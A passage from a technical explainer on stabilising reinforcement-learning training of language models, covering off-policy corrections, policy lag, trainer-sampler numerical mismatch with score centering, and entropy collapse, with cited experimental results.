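| DPPO | The change in probability at each token | Drops the token's gradient if the update would push it further out | Needs a new threshold |

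**CISPO**, which the Chinese company MiniMax introduced with its M1 model, keeps tokens that PPO would drop. Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.30 and its advantage is positive. The ratio is 3, so PPO gives the token no further gradient. CISPO, with an upper limit of 1.2, gives it a weight of 1.2 and keeps raising its probability. This helps with rare tokens that mark a change in the reasoning, but CISPO doesn't stop the policy from drifting. In tests by Qi and colleagues, training with a version of CISPO collapsed.

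**GSPO**, an earlier method from the Qwen team, gives every token in a rollout of T tokens the same ratio, the T-th root of the product of all the token ratios. For 10,000 tokens with ratios of 1.001, the root is 1.001, while the product is about 22,000. This keeps the numbers manageable, but it is no longer the exact correction. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with and without the importance weights on a 30-billion-parameter model, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This suggests that the weights matter little and that GSPO's benefit comes from its clipping. *HISPO* (2026) argues that GSPO cannot treat a good passage differently from a bad one because it treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit. GSPO was still in use in October 2026, as the base objective for the search agents in *Glasseek* (2026).

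Ordinary PPO uses the old policy for both the denominator of the importance ratio and the center of the clipping range. Decoupled PPO separates these two uses. Suppose the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10, a recent version gives it 0.15, and the advantage is positive. With a clipping range of 20%, ordinary PPO clips at 0.12, so the token gets no gradient, and the policy stays tied to an older, worse version of itself. Decoupled PPO centers the range on the recent version, so the token contributes to the gradient until its probability passes 0.18. A separate weight of 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5 corrects for the difference between the old and recent versions.

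Fu and colleagues measured how much the decoupled objective helps by raising the cap on lag while they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model scored 29.3% on AIME 2024 before training and 42.0% after training with no lag. With ordinary PPO, it scored 41.8% at a maximum lag of 1, 40.0% at 2, 23.3% at 4 and 35.7% at 8. With the decoupled objective, it scored 42.1%, 41.8%, 42.2% and 41.0% at the same lags, then 38.7% at 16 and 36.9% with no cap. Each result comes from one run, and ordinary PPO did worse at a lag of 4 than at 8 or 16, so some of the drop at 4 is probably bad luck. But the decoupled objective scored higher than ordinary PPO at every lag.

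Qi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion after a stable method collapsed when they switched it to a decoupled objective. The two results may be compatible, because the gap between the policies had different causes. Fu and colleagues used rollouts from versions several training steps old, and centering the clipping on a more recent version helps with that. In the test by Qi and colleagues, the new center had the same weights as the version that wrote the rollouts, and only the trainer's numerical results differed from the sampler's. Moving the center therefore meant that clipping could no longer limit this numerical mismatch. Qi and colleagues also found that truncating token ratios hastened collapse, whereas Huang and colleagues found that truncating whole-rollout ratios at 8 delayed collapse longer than any other clipping or masking method they tried. The best remedy seems to depend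 on how much of the gap comes from using old rollouts.

**DPPO** limits updates by the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although the policy has moved less than 1% of its probability. PPO doesn't clip a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, because the ratio is 0.81, although the policy has moved 19% of its probability to other tokens. DPPO's simplest form drops a token when |π − μ|, the difference between its probabilities under the current policy and the one that generated it, exceeds a threshold and the update would increase that difference. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and stayed stable, and it outperformed the competing methods even when they used routing replay and it did not.

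### Why old wrong answers are dangerous

Qi and colleagues looked for the updates that cause collapse by starting with a method that had no limits on its updates, which collapsed, and adding the smallest restriction that would prevent this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy. Training no longer collapsed when they stopped updating tokens in wrong answers once the tokens' probability had fallen by 0.5 or more. This blocked at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent collapse.

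Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why wrong answers are the problem. Suppose correct answers have a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, and the trainer applies the ordinary policy gradient to old answers without importance ratios. It is then maximizing

J = Σ over correct answers of μ(y) log π(y) − Σ over wrong answers of μ(y) log π(y)

The first sum has an upper limit because the logarithm of a probability can't exceed 0. But log π has no lower limit, so the second part of J can grow without limit. Cutting a wrong answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.3 · μ(y) to J, and cutting it from 0.0001 to 0.00001 adds the same amount. The trainer therefore keeps lowering the probability of an answer that the policy has already stopped giving. Because all answers share the same weights, this eventually damages the good answers too.

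Training on fresh answers doesn't have this problem. When a wrong answer's probability falls to 0.001, the model writes it about once in a thousand tries, so training rarely pushes its probability down further. With old answers, a wrong answer y appears with frequency μ(y), which was set by the older model and doesn't change as the policy learns.

An importance ratio, π/μ, divides the current model's probability of giving an answer by the older version's. Weighting wrong answers by this ratio reduces their effect on training as the model becomes less likely to give them. If the old version gave a wrong answer 10% of the time and the current one gives it 0.1% of the time, the answer's weight falls to 0.01. But the same ratio would also shrink the weight of a correct answer that has become rare, when it most needs reinforcement. Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE therefore always gives correct answers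 a weight of 1 and gives wrong answers a weight of π/μ, capped at 1. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective then has an upper bound, and that it has none if the weight on wrong answers can't fall to zero.

One experiment tested the tapered method by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school mathematics, using one fixed set of answers throughout. Without any correction, accuracy rose and then collapsed, and most of the model's final outputs were invalid. PPO stalled because most examples soon left its clipping range. With the tapered method, accuracy kept improving. Ordinary importance sampling did equally well under the default settings, but it left the model worse than before training in a harder test, where 60% of the answers were wrong and the limit on the gradient was looser.

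Training was stable when the wrong answers were thrown away, but accuracy was substantially lower. The best results came when correct answers made up only 10% to 20% of the effective weight. These experiments used answers of at most 512 tokens. On much longer answers, the ratio for a whole answer would vary so much that many wrong answers would get a weight near zero by chance.

### How much lag can a run tolerate?

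Lag does harm only if the policy changes much in the meantime, which depends on the learning rate as well as the length of the lag. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained Llama models of one and three billion parameters with plain GRPO and gave the sampler new weights every S updates. Runs were stable when S times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. So doubling the interval halved the highest learning rate that worked.

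Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. They collapsed after 32 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷, whatever the interval. An engineer who cuts the learning rate and sees 300 healthy updates therefore can't tell from that short test whether the change prevented a collapse or only postponed it. Below the boundary, runs with S = 32 stayed healthy for about 1,400 updates. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same timing rule but lasted twice as long at a given learning rate.

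In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of how lag leads to collapse. They measured the cosine between each gradient and the one before it. In synchronous training it stayed near zero, so successive updates were nearly perpendicular. With lag, successive gradients became more aligned. Sixteen perpendicular steps of length 1 move the weights a distance of 4, but if the steps are aligned the distance is 16, so alignment acts like a much higher learning rate in one direction. A 1.7-billion-parameter model collapsed around step 220 at a lag of 8, step 150 at 16 and step 130 at 32. At a lag of 16, the alignment rose as early as step 80.

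Their remedy shrinks the part of each gradient that points along the previous one, and skips the update if the two are extremely aligned. With this remedy, an 8-billion-parameter model trained at a lag of 16 averaged 53.7% over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for plain GRPO at the same lag and 53.8% for synchronous training. Alignment is less reliable as an early warning of collapse. Song and colleagues, who include GAC's first author, found that near the boundary of stability the cosine fell to a healthy level and rose again only around the time of the collapse.

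Huang and colleagues' *VCPO* lowers the learning rate whenever the effective sample size falls. The rate scales with the square root of the effective sample size, so it halves when the effective sample size drops to a quarter of its normal level. VCPO also uses a baseline that gives more weight to rollouts with large ratios and large gradients, since those cause most of the noise. At a lag of 12, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably with VCPO, while most of the alternatives collapsed. In a stress test on a 7-billion-parameter model, VCPO remained stable at a lag of 128 and matched synchronous training.

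The largest speedup came at a much smaller lag. On mathematics with tool use, VCPO at a lag of 2 scored 27.8% on AIME 2025 after 169 GPU-hours, while synchronous training scored 26.7% after 420, so VCPO was about 2.5 times as fast. Each update was about 1.8 times as fast, and VCPO needed only 220 updates instead of 300. By a lag of 10, increasing the lag further no longer sped up training, so there was no practical reason to go to 128.

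Laboratories can therefore choose most of their lag, and several methods already handle the useful range on models of up to about 8 billion parameters. They have less choice when tasks are long. If a rollout takes two hours and the trainer updates every ten minutes, the policy changes twelve times before the rollout is finished. The trainer can update less often, or the sampler can switch versions partway through, in which case only the later text comes from a recent version. If the rule that Song and colleagues found also holds for large models, doubling the length of a task requires halving the learning rate, unless a correction such as VCPO or GAC compensates for the extra lag.

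## Why can tiny numerical differences make a run collapse?

Runs with no policy lag can collapse too. In *When Speed Kills Stability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance described four failed GRPO runs that trained Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems using tools. Each step used 1,024 rollouts, 16 for each of 64 prompts. The off-policy runs split this batch into four updates, while the on-policy runs made only one, so the answers came from the same weights that were being updated. The runs improved steadily for a while, and then the gradient norm exploded. The usual fixes didn't work. Because even the simpler on-policy runs had failed, the researchers began to suspect the software underneath the algorithm.

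The sampler and the trainer are usually separate programs, one built to generate text quickly and the other to compute gradients accurately. Even with identical weights, they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. This *training-inference mismatch* turns supposedly on-policy training into off-policy training, as Yao, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, a month before the ByteDance study. They worked with a dense 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, in which every token passes through all the weights, so the problem isn't confined to mixture-of-experts models. They corrected for it with a capped importance ratio, which several open-source training packages soon added.

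### Where the differences come from

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it often has to round the result of an addition. The order of the additions then affects the total. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit format whose only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6:

(0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 1 + 2 = 3

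0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 0.5 + 2 = 2

In the second line, 0.5 + 2 should be 2.5, but the format has no 2.5 and rounds it to 2. The same thing happens with the last addition.

Models normally train in finer formats, but the effect remains. Google engineers Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) show it in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*. Just above 2, the values that bfloat16 can store are 0.015625 apart. If you add 0.0078125 to 2, the result rounds back to 2, however many times you repeat the addition. But if you add 0.0078125 to itself first, then add that sum to 2, you get 2.015625.

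A large model adds up thousands of products to get a single intermediate value, and the sampler and trainer rarely add them in the same order. The sampler writes one token at a time for many rollouts at once, while the trainer processes all the tokens of a finished rollout in parallel. GPU *kernels*, the programs that carry out operations, may split up a sum differently depending on the shape of the input, so two programs can get different results even when they use the same kernels. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* starts from the fact that commercial models can give different answers to the same question even when set to always pick the most likely token.

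The number of GPUs also affects the result. When several GPUs share one matrix multiplication, each computes part of the sum, and a sampler running on two GPUs combines the parts differently from a trainer running on eight. Larger differences arise when the sampler uses fewer bits per number than the trainer, or when one program has a bug that the other doesn't.

Mixture-of-experts models can also amplify rounding errors through their router, which scores sub-networks called experts and sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied, an error in the last digit can change which one the router picks. The token then passes through different weights, which can change its probability by much more than the original rounding error.

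### A pull toward the sampler

Errors this small would do little harm if they averaged out over many rollouts. Marek and Ryabinin show that some of them don't. Suppose the trainer gives the next token probability p and the sampler gives it q. Write s for ∇ log p, the direction that makes the token more likely. (Statisticians call s the *score*, which has nothing to do with the grade an answer receives.) The sampler picks the tokens, so the expected update is an average over q:

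E_q[R · s] = E_q[R] · E_q[s] + Cov_q(R, s)

This is the rule that the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The covariance provides the learning signal because it measures which tokens go along with higher rewards. The first term, called *drift*, contains the reward only as an average, so it has no information about which token was the better choice.

The drift is zero when the sampler and trainer assign the same probabilities, because ∇ log p averages to zero over choices drawn from p itself. Subtracting a baseline is harmless for the same reason. When the sampler's probabilities q differ from the trainer's probabilities p, the average becomes Σ q ∇ log p, which is usually not zero. This is the gradient that would train p to match q.

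Suppose a policy has one adjustable weight and two possible tokens, A and B. The trainer gives each token a probability of 0.50, so the score s is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Because of rounding, the sampler gives A a probability of 0.52. The average score is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = +0.02, so training makes A more likely even if both tokens always earn a reward of 1.

If the sampler never changed, A's probability would stop rising once the trainer reached 0.52. But the sampler receives the trainer's new weights after each update. Suppose its rounding error still adds 0.02. When the trainer reaches 0.52, the sampler is at 0.54, and when the trainer reaches 0.54, the sampler is at 0.56. A's probability keeps rising even though A is no better than B.

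This also explains why imitation learning is much more robust than RL. A model can learn from text that a different model wrote, even when the two models' probabilities differ far more and nothing corrects for the difference. The teacher stays the same, so the student settles at the closest match it can find. In RL, the teacher is a slightly distorted copy of the student and changes whenever the student does.

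Marek and Ryabinin tested the idea on a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They shifted the sampler's weights slightly to create a mismatch. When the sampler followed the trainer, training was least stable with rewards of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and most stable when they subtracted the group's average reward. This fits the formula, in which the average reward multiplies the drift. When the sampler never changed, the order reversed, and only the 1-and-0 rewards were stable. The other reward schemes probably failed for the reason Le Roux and colleagues identified, that a trainer can keep lowering the probability of an old wrong answer indefinitely.

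GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, but this only shrinks the drift. A group's advantages add up to zero over the whole prompt, not at each point within a rollout. Suppose the policy solves a problem half the time, and one rollout has reached a point from which 90% of continuations succeed. The expected advantage there is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4, so the trainer moves toward the sampler. After a mistake that leaves only a 10% chance of success, the expected advantage is −0.4, so the trainer moves away from the sampler. This happens even at tokens that don't affect the result. Such tokens always add noise, which a larger batch reduces, but a mismatch between the trainer and sampler also adds a bias that remains at any batch size. A perfect critic would remove this bias by predicting the chance of success at each point and subtracting it, but real critics are only approximate.

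### Subtracting the drift

Marek and Ryabinin propose *score centering*, which replaces s with s − E_q[s]. In the two-token example, A's +0.5 becomes +0.48 and B's −0.5 becomes −0.52. The average is now 0.52 × 0.48 − 0.48 × 0.52 = 0, and only the covariance is left. If the sampler and trainer agree, E_q[s] is zero and the method changes nothing.

Importance ratios also cancel drift. Here they would be 0.50 / 0.52, or about 0.96, for A and 0.50 / 0.48, or about 1.04, for B, which again brings the average to zero. But practical methods cap the very large ratios of rare tokens or discard those tokens, so some of the drift remains. Score centering subtracts a term that depends only on the text so far, so a rare token can't inflate that term.

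Computing that term exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens each, and Qwen3's vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, storing these probabilities would take about 20 terabytes per batch. The researchers saved only the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at each position and filled in the rest from the trainer's probabilities. Saving 32 worked equally well in their tests, and run times stayed within 1% of normal.

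The first set of tests added a fixed random offset, at three sizes, to the sampler's weights while training a 0.6-billion-parameter model. DPPO, which limits the change in each token's probability, collapsed at around step 160 with the smallest offset, step 80 with the middle one and step 20 with the largest. Truncated importance sampling survived the smallest offset but collapsed at around step 180 with the middle one and step 40 with the largest. Only score centering, alone or combined with an importance-sampling method, trained stably with the largest offset. Larger mismatches led to earlier collapse, as one would expect if drift builds up from step to step. The ranking of the methods may not carry over to ordinary runs, because DPPO had been stable in tests by Qi and colleagues with the normal kind of mismatch.

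The next tests used *quantization*, which stores numbers in fewer bits to speed up text generation. Only the sampler was quantized, and the trainer kept its 16-bit format. The table shows the results for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model learning mathematics. The "cache" holds the sampler's earlier calculations for the text so far.

| Sampler's number format | No correction | Truncated importance sampling | Score centering |
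|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 58%, stable | about the same | about the same |
| FP8, with a 4-bit floating-point cache | collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit integer cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The 52% and 51% results are effectively tied. The gap between 30% and 12% is real, based on four runs for score centering and three for the alternative. These figures measure accuracy on the answers the sampler generated during training, so part of the fall from 58% to 30% may just be because a model with less precise numbers writes worse answers.

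Marek and Ryabinin say they made the mismatch severe on purpose, because under milder conditions the best methods all performed alike and they couldn't do runs long enough to separate them. They also kept answers short, at no more than 1,024 tokens for the large model. They argue that a strong mismatch over hundreds of steps reasonably approximates a weak one over thousands. The collapse times make that plausible but don't prove it. Where a token does affect the reward, the learning signal may be strong enough to limit a small drift, and the policy would then end up slightly off target without collapsing.

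Score centering is also weaker against old rollouts. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best when combined with importance sampling. PPO's clipping coped with this lag but failed under 8-bit quantization, which makes sense for a method designed to limit how far the policy moves. *Regularized Score Centering* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains that score centering falls short on old rollouts because a token's reward still depends on how the older policy finished the answer. A token that opens a promising approach may look like a bad choice because the older policy usually got the rest wrong, even though the current policy would get it right.

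Their solution is to add a penalty, β · KL(π ‖ μ), where μ is the version of the policy that generated the rollouts. Unlike the usual KL penalty, this one ties the policy to a recent version of itself, which is replaced each time the sampler gets new weights. Combined with truncated importance sampling, the penalty gave the best final score on all six agent tasks in the study. On AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, the average score was 14.3% higher than with score centering alone. On BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, the score was 9.9 times that of the strongest baseline, probably because the baseline had learned very little.

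### When the mismatch grows

The two-token example assumed a constant rounding error. But in mixture-of-experts models, the mismatch often grows during training, which is strange because the hardware and software stay the same and the sampler gets fresh weights at every step. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* that the training objective causes this growth.

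Let X be one token's contribution to the number that the trainer maximizes. The trainer should average X over text drawn from its own probabilities, p, but it gets text drawn from the sampler's, q. The difference between the two averages is

E_q[X] − E_p[X] = Cov_p(X, q/p)

So the trainer is in effect maximizing the intended objective plus this covariance. It can increase the covariance by changing the weights so that the sampler overestimates the tokens that contribute most. This does not improve performance on the task, and it moves the model toward weights at which the two programs disagree more. Dong and colleagues call this *objective-level hacking*, by analogy with reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in the grader. Objective-level hacking can happen even with a perfect grader, because the flaw is in how the trainer weights the tokens.

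The researchers ran their experiments on the same family of 30-billion-parameter model, with four updates per batch. They first added truncated importance sampling to GRPO. This doesn't change the kernels, yet the mismatch grew much more slowly, which suggests that hardware and software weren't its only cause. Entropy also fell more slowly, and the score on AIME 2024 improved. The mismatch still grew, so they looked for another source.

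They found one in clipping, which is supposed to keep training stable. When they lowered the upper limit on each token's ratio from 1.28 to 1.24 and then to 1.20, more tokens were clipped and the mismatch grew faster. GSPO, which clips whole rollouts, clipped about 15% of the data at the start of training, compared with roughly 0.2% for token-level clipping, yet its mismatch showed no abnormal growth. The harm therefore seems to come more from treating tokens in the same rollout differently than from the amount of data discarded. GSPO also differs from GRPO in other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

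This explanation overlaps a great deal with the one based on drift. In the example with two tokens, suppose A earns 1 and B earns 0. The expected update is 0.26 with the sampler's probabilities and 0.25 with the trainer's, so the total error is 0.01. Drift accounts for 0.52 × 0.02 = 0.0104 of it, and the other −0.0004 comes from measuring the covariance on the sampler's tokens. So for a single token, drift is nearly all of the error that Dong and colleagues describe.

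With drift, the policy can move off course even if the mismatch between the two programs stays the same size, whereas objective-level hacking makes the mismatch grow. Drift is the simpler explanation and covers dense models and artificial offsets, but objective-level hacking also explains the growing mismatch and the odd effect of clipping. A good test would be to measure the mismatch in a long mixture-of-experts run with score centering, which should stop the growth if drift is causing it.

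*Beyond Precision* (2026) also reports that the size of the mismatch depends on the model's current weights, rather than being fixed by the software, and that smaller updates suppress it. The paper proposes scheduling the learning rate. This is easy to try, but a lower learning rate slows learning, and in Song and colleagues' experiments on lag, it sometimes only postponed the collapse.

### Making the two programs agree

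Engineers can also reduce the mismatch itself instead of correcting the update for it. The easiest step is to switch both programs from bfloat16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses ten of them for fractional digits and bfloat16 uses only seven, so FP16's rounding steps are eight times finer. But FP16 covers a much narrower range of sizes, so very small gradients can round to zero unless the software scales them up first. According to Marek and Ryabinin, the switch greatly reduces the mismatch but doesn't eliminate it.

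With *routing replay*, the sampler records which experts it used for each token, and the trainer sends the token through the same ones. This prevents a rounding error from causing a large jump when experts are nearly tied, though smaller errors inside each expert remain. The trainer also sometimes updates experts that its own router would not have picked. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that the tradeoff is worthwhile when there is lag, since their runs collapsed early without routing replay.

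Removing the mismatch completely requires controlling the order of every addition. *Batch-invariant* kernels add numbers in the same order however many rollouts the GPU is processing. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces kernels that also keep the order the same when the number of GPUs changes, by adding partial sums in a fixed tree-shaped order within and across GPUs. When the sampler and trainer both used these kernels, the divergence between their probabilities was zero.

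Google's engineers did the same for TPUs, the company's own AI chips, and tested it on 64 of them. Their kernels process each matrix in fixed blocks and keep the running total in 32 bits. Each chip then adds the partial results in the same order. The trainer reuses the sampler's forward computation and adds only the rules for computing gradients. To find where a mismatch starts, Zhang and colleagues first compare the probabilities the sampler computes while generating each token with those the same software computes when it processes the finished text. They then compare those with the trainer's probabilities. All three have to match to the last bit.

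Eliminating the mismatch makes a run slower. In August 2026, *IsoExec* (Jiang and the SkyRL team, 2026) reported results from matching the trainer in SkyRL, an open-source training package, to vLLM, a widely used open-source sampler. Training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model took 25% longer than usual over 50 steps. The next month, Marek and Ryabinin wrote that eliminating the mismatch completely was impractical because generation would become much slower. But by October, *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had reported only an 8.7% reduction in generation speed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 25%, which covers the whole training loop. Still, an 8.7% reduction in generation speed is worth accepting for a long run that might otherwise collapse.

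Each new model architecture needs its own matched kernels, which used to take a lot of engineering work. Shen and colleagues now have an AI coding agent do this work, following written instructions. On the day Kimi K3.1, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was released, they had a matched version of it.

Even a matched sampler lags behind the trainer when the two run at the same time. Shen and colleagues argue that this lag and the numerical mismatch need different treatment. Lag changes the probabilities smoothly, and ordinary importance ratios correct for it, but the numerical mismatch fluctuates, and its effects persist despite the ratios. *REINFORCE Zero*, a method from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact, therefore matches the kernels first and then weights each token by its ratio, without capping the ratios or discarding anything.

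REINFORCE Zero trained stably for 20,000 updates, nearly twice as many as R1-Zero's run. It used lags of 2 and 8 on mathematics and still learned at a lag of 64 on tasks with tools. This is good evidence that, at least for this method, the numerical mismatch caused much of the trouble people blamed on lag. Its training steps were also 2.40 times as fast as in synchronous training with the same matched kernels.

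This result also doesn't quite fit the theory of drift, under which uncapped importance ratios cancel the drift whatever its cause and so should have worked without matched kernels. The most likely explanation is variance, because numerical errors can occasionally produce very large ratios, which make the gradient too noisy even when it is right on average.

### Can the sampler use fewer bits?

Generating text is slow, so laboratories would like the sampler to use 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers. Researchers disagree about whether this is safe. Marek and Ryabinin cite work by Qiu and colleagues in which FP8 rollouts were stable with only token-level importance ratios. Marek and Ryabinin's own FP8 run was stable for 800 steps without any correction. But Microsoft saw runs diverge even with 16-bit sampling, after trying to keep the mismatch small.

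Marek and Ryabinin think the length of the runs explains this. If drift accumulates, a very long run may collapse even with a small mismatch, while a short run may finish before a larger mismatch causes trouble. Model size may also explain it. The developers of SGLang, another open-source sampler, found that when a 16-bit trainer learned from FP8 rollouts, the mismatch got worse as mixture-of-experts models got larger. Tests on a 30-billion-parameter model may therefore be a poor guide to how a trillion-parameter model will behave.

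LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025), from the same developers, used FP8 in the trainer as well. This removed the part of the mismatch caused by quantization and made training faster and more stable. So the number of bits seems to matter less than whether both programs round the same way. An FP8 trainer computes its gradients less precisely, but that error doesn't pull the policy toward a distorted copy of itself.

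Matching the sampler and trainer exactly gets harder with fewer bits, because gradients need more precision than text generation does. A laboratory that wants a 4-bit sampler and a 16-bit trainer can't make the two match exactly, so it has to rely on a correction. Score centering is the best correction tested so far under such conditions, but with the 4-bit integer cache it reached only about half the accuracy of the plain FP8 run.

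## Why do a model's answers lose their variety, or turn to noise?

Even with fresh rollouts and a perfectly matched sampler and trainer, RL changes how varied a policy's answers are. Entropy, a measure of this variety, usually drops steeply early in a run, until the policy gives nearly the same answer every time. In other runs it rises sharply and the text turns to noise. Verma saw both while training one search agent. In the first version, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring, while in a later version entropy rose sharply.

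### How a likely answer crowds out the others

Suppose a policy has three ways to answer a problem: a correct solution by algebra, a correct solution by geometry, and a mistake. It starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The network gives each answer a raw score, called a *logit*, and the answer's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that one average step of the policy gradient changes an answer's logit by

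Δz = η · π · A

where η is the learning rate, π is the answer's probability and A is its advantage. The average reward is 0.7 at the start, so both correct solutions have an advantage of +0.3 and the mistake has −0.7. With η = 2, far higher than in real training so that the effect is easy to see, the logits change by +0.30 for algebra, +0.12 for geometry and −0.42 for the mistake. Repeating the calculation gives:

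| Updates | Algebra (correct) | Geometry (correct) | Mistake | Success rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 70% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.615 | 0.205 | 0.180 | 82% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.684 | 0.197 | 0.119 | 88% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.726 | 0.187 | 0.087 | 91% | 0.76 |

The algebra and geometry solutions earn the same reward, but algebra's logit at first rises 2.5 times as much because the policy uses algebra 2.5 times as often. By the third update, geometry is less likely than it was at the start, even though it was right every time.

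If this continues over many problems, exploration ends. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts, and one with a probability of 0.01% appears in fewer than one group in a thousand, and a solution that is never sampled can't earn a reward. When all the rollouts in a group agree, the trainer also has no differences to compare, which is why *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) links low entropy to a shortage of useful gradients.

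For small steps, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π, π · A)

When the likely answers are also the better ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. For the first update in the example, the formula predicts a fall of 0.06, but entropy falls by 0.10 because the step is large. If geometry had been the only correct answer, the first update would have raised entropy from 1.03 to 1.08.

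Cui and colleagues measured both sides of the formula while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The covariance followed nearly the same curve as the fall in entropy and stayed positive throughout. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's confidence was a more reliable sign of a correct answer. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, later found that a similar approximation correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell between neighboring checkpoints in 95.5% of cases, excluding failed runs.

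### Does accuracy have to be paid for in entropy?

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. Of the total fall in entropy over 2,400 updates, 73% came in the first 200, and so did 76% of the gain in accuracy. In every experiment, a simple curve fit accuracy R against entropy H:

R = −a · e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data, but they were the same for all three RL algorithms compared. With made-up values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.6, a policy with an entropy of 0.5 scores 27%, one with 0.05 scores 39%, and one with zero scores 40%. Entropy can't go below zero, so accuracy can't rise above b − a. On this view, more compute would barely improve a run whose entropy is already close to zero.

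Fitted to only the first 36 steps, the curve predicted the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. But this doesn't show that lower entropy causes higher accuracy. Both change quickly at first and then level off, and a smooth curve with two adjustable constants can fit many such pairs. Cui and colleagues say that the relation may not be universal.

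A better test is to stop entropy from falling and see whether accuracy still improves. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its level before training, about 0.37. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and finished at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% without the bonus, so the model didn't have to lose entropy to improve. Across 19 versions of the training method, average accuracy on five mathematics tests stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%, while entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88.

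Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and also found no stable link between entropy and accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero in the first quarter of training, yet the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 71.0% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The best method reached 77.2%. The curve therefore seems to describe what happens when nobody controls entropy, and its ceiling is not a limit on RL in general.

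### When entropy rises instead

The four collapses that YSS and colleagues studied all came with a sharp rise in entropy. To find out which updates caused it, they estimated each token's effect on entropy at its own position in the text:

ΔH ≈ −η · ρ · A · [ p(log p + H) − Σ pⱼ²(log pⱼ + H) ]

Here p is the probability of the token the sampler drew, ρ is its importance ratio, H is the entropy at that position, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Setting η and ρ to 1 gives these predicted changes:

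| Token drawn | In a correct rollout (A = +1) | In a wrong rollout (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.9) | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Rare (0.1) | +0.36 | −0.36 |

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes the same four cases and argues that entropy collapses because the cases that lower it consistently outweigh the others. A rare token has nine times the effect of a likely one, but the policy draws it one-ninth as often. If both tokens had the same average advantage, their effects would cancel exactly. Entropy falls if the likely token does better on average and rises if the rare one does.

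The estimate is rough because it treats each position separately, whereas in a real network every update changes weights that all positions share. Still, when YSS and colleagues summed the estimates over training, the total tracked the measured entropy up to the collapse, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.95.

They then tested whether these updates caused the collapse. One filter dropped every token with a predicted change (leaving out the learning rate) above 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the run. All four runs with this filter stayed stable throughout training. A second filter also dropped tokens with a predicted change below −0.1, and all four runs collapsed sooner than with no filter. On Gemma with MATH-500, the unfiltered run began to fail around step 500 and the run with the second filter around step 250. The second filter discards more updates than the first, so the first can't be working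 just by slowing training. Two more random seeds on a question-answering task gave the same pattern.

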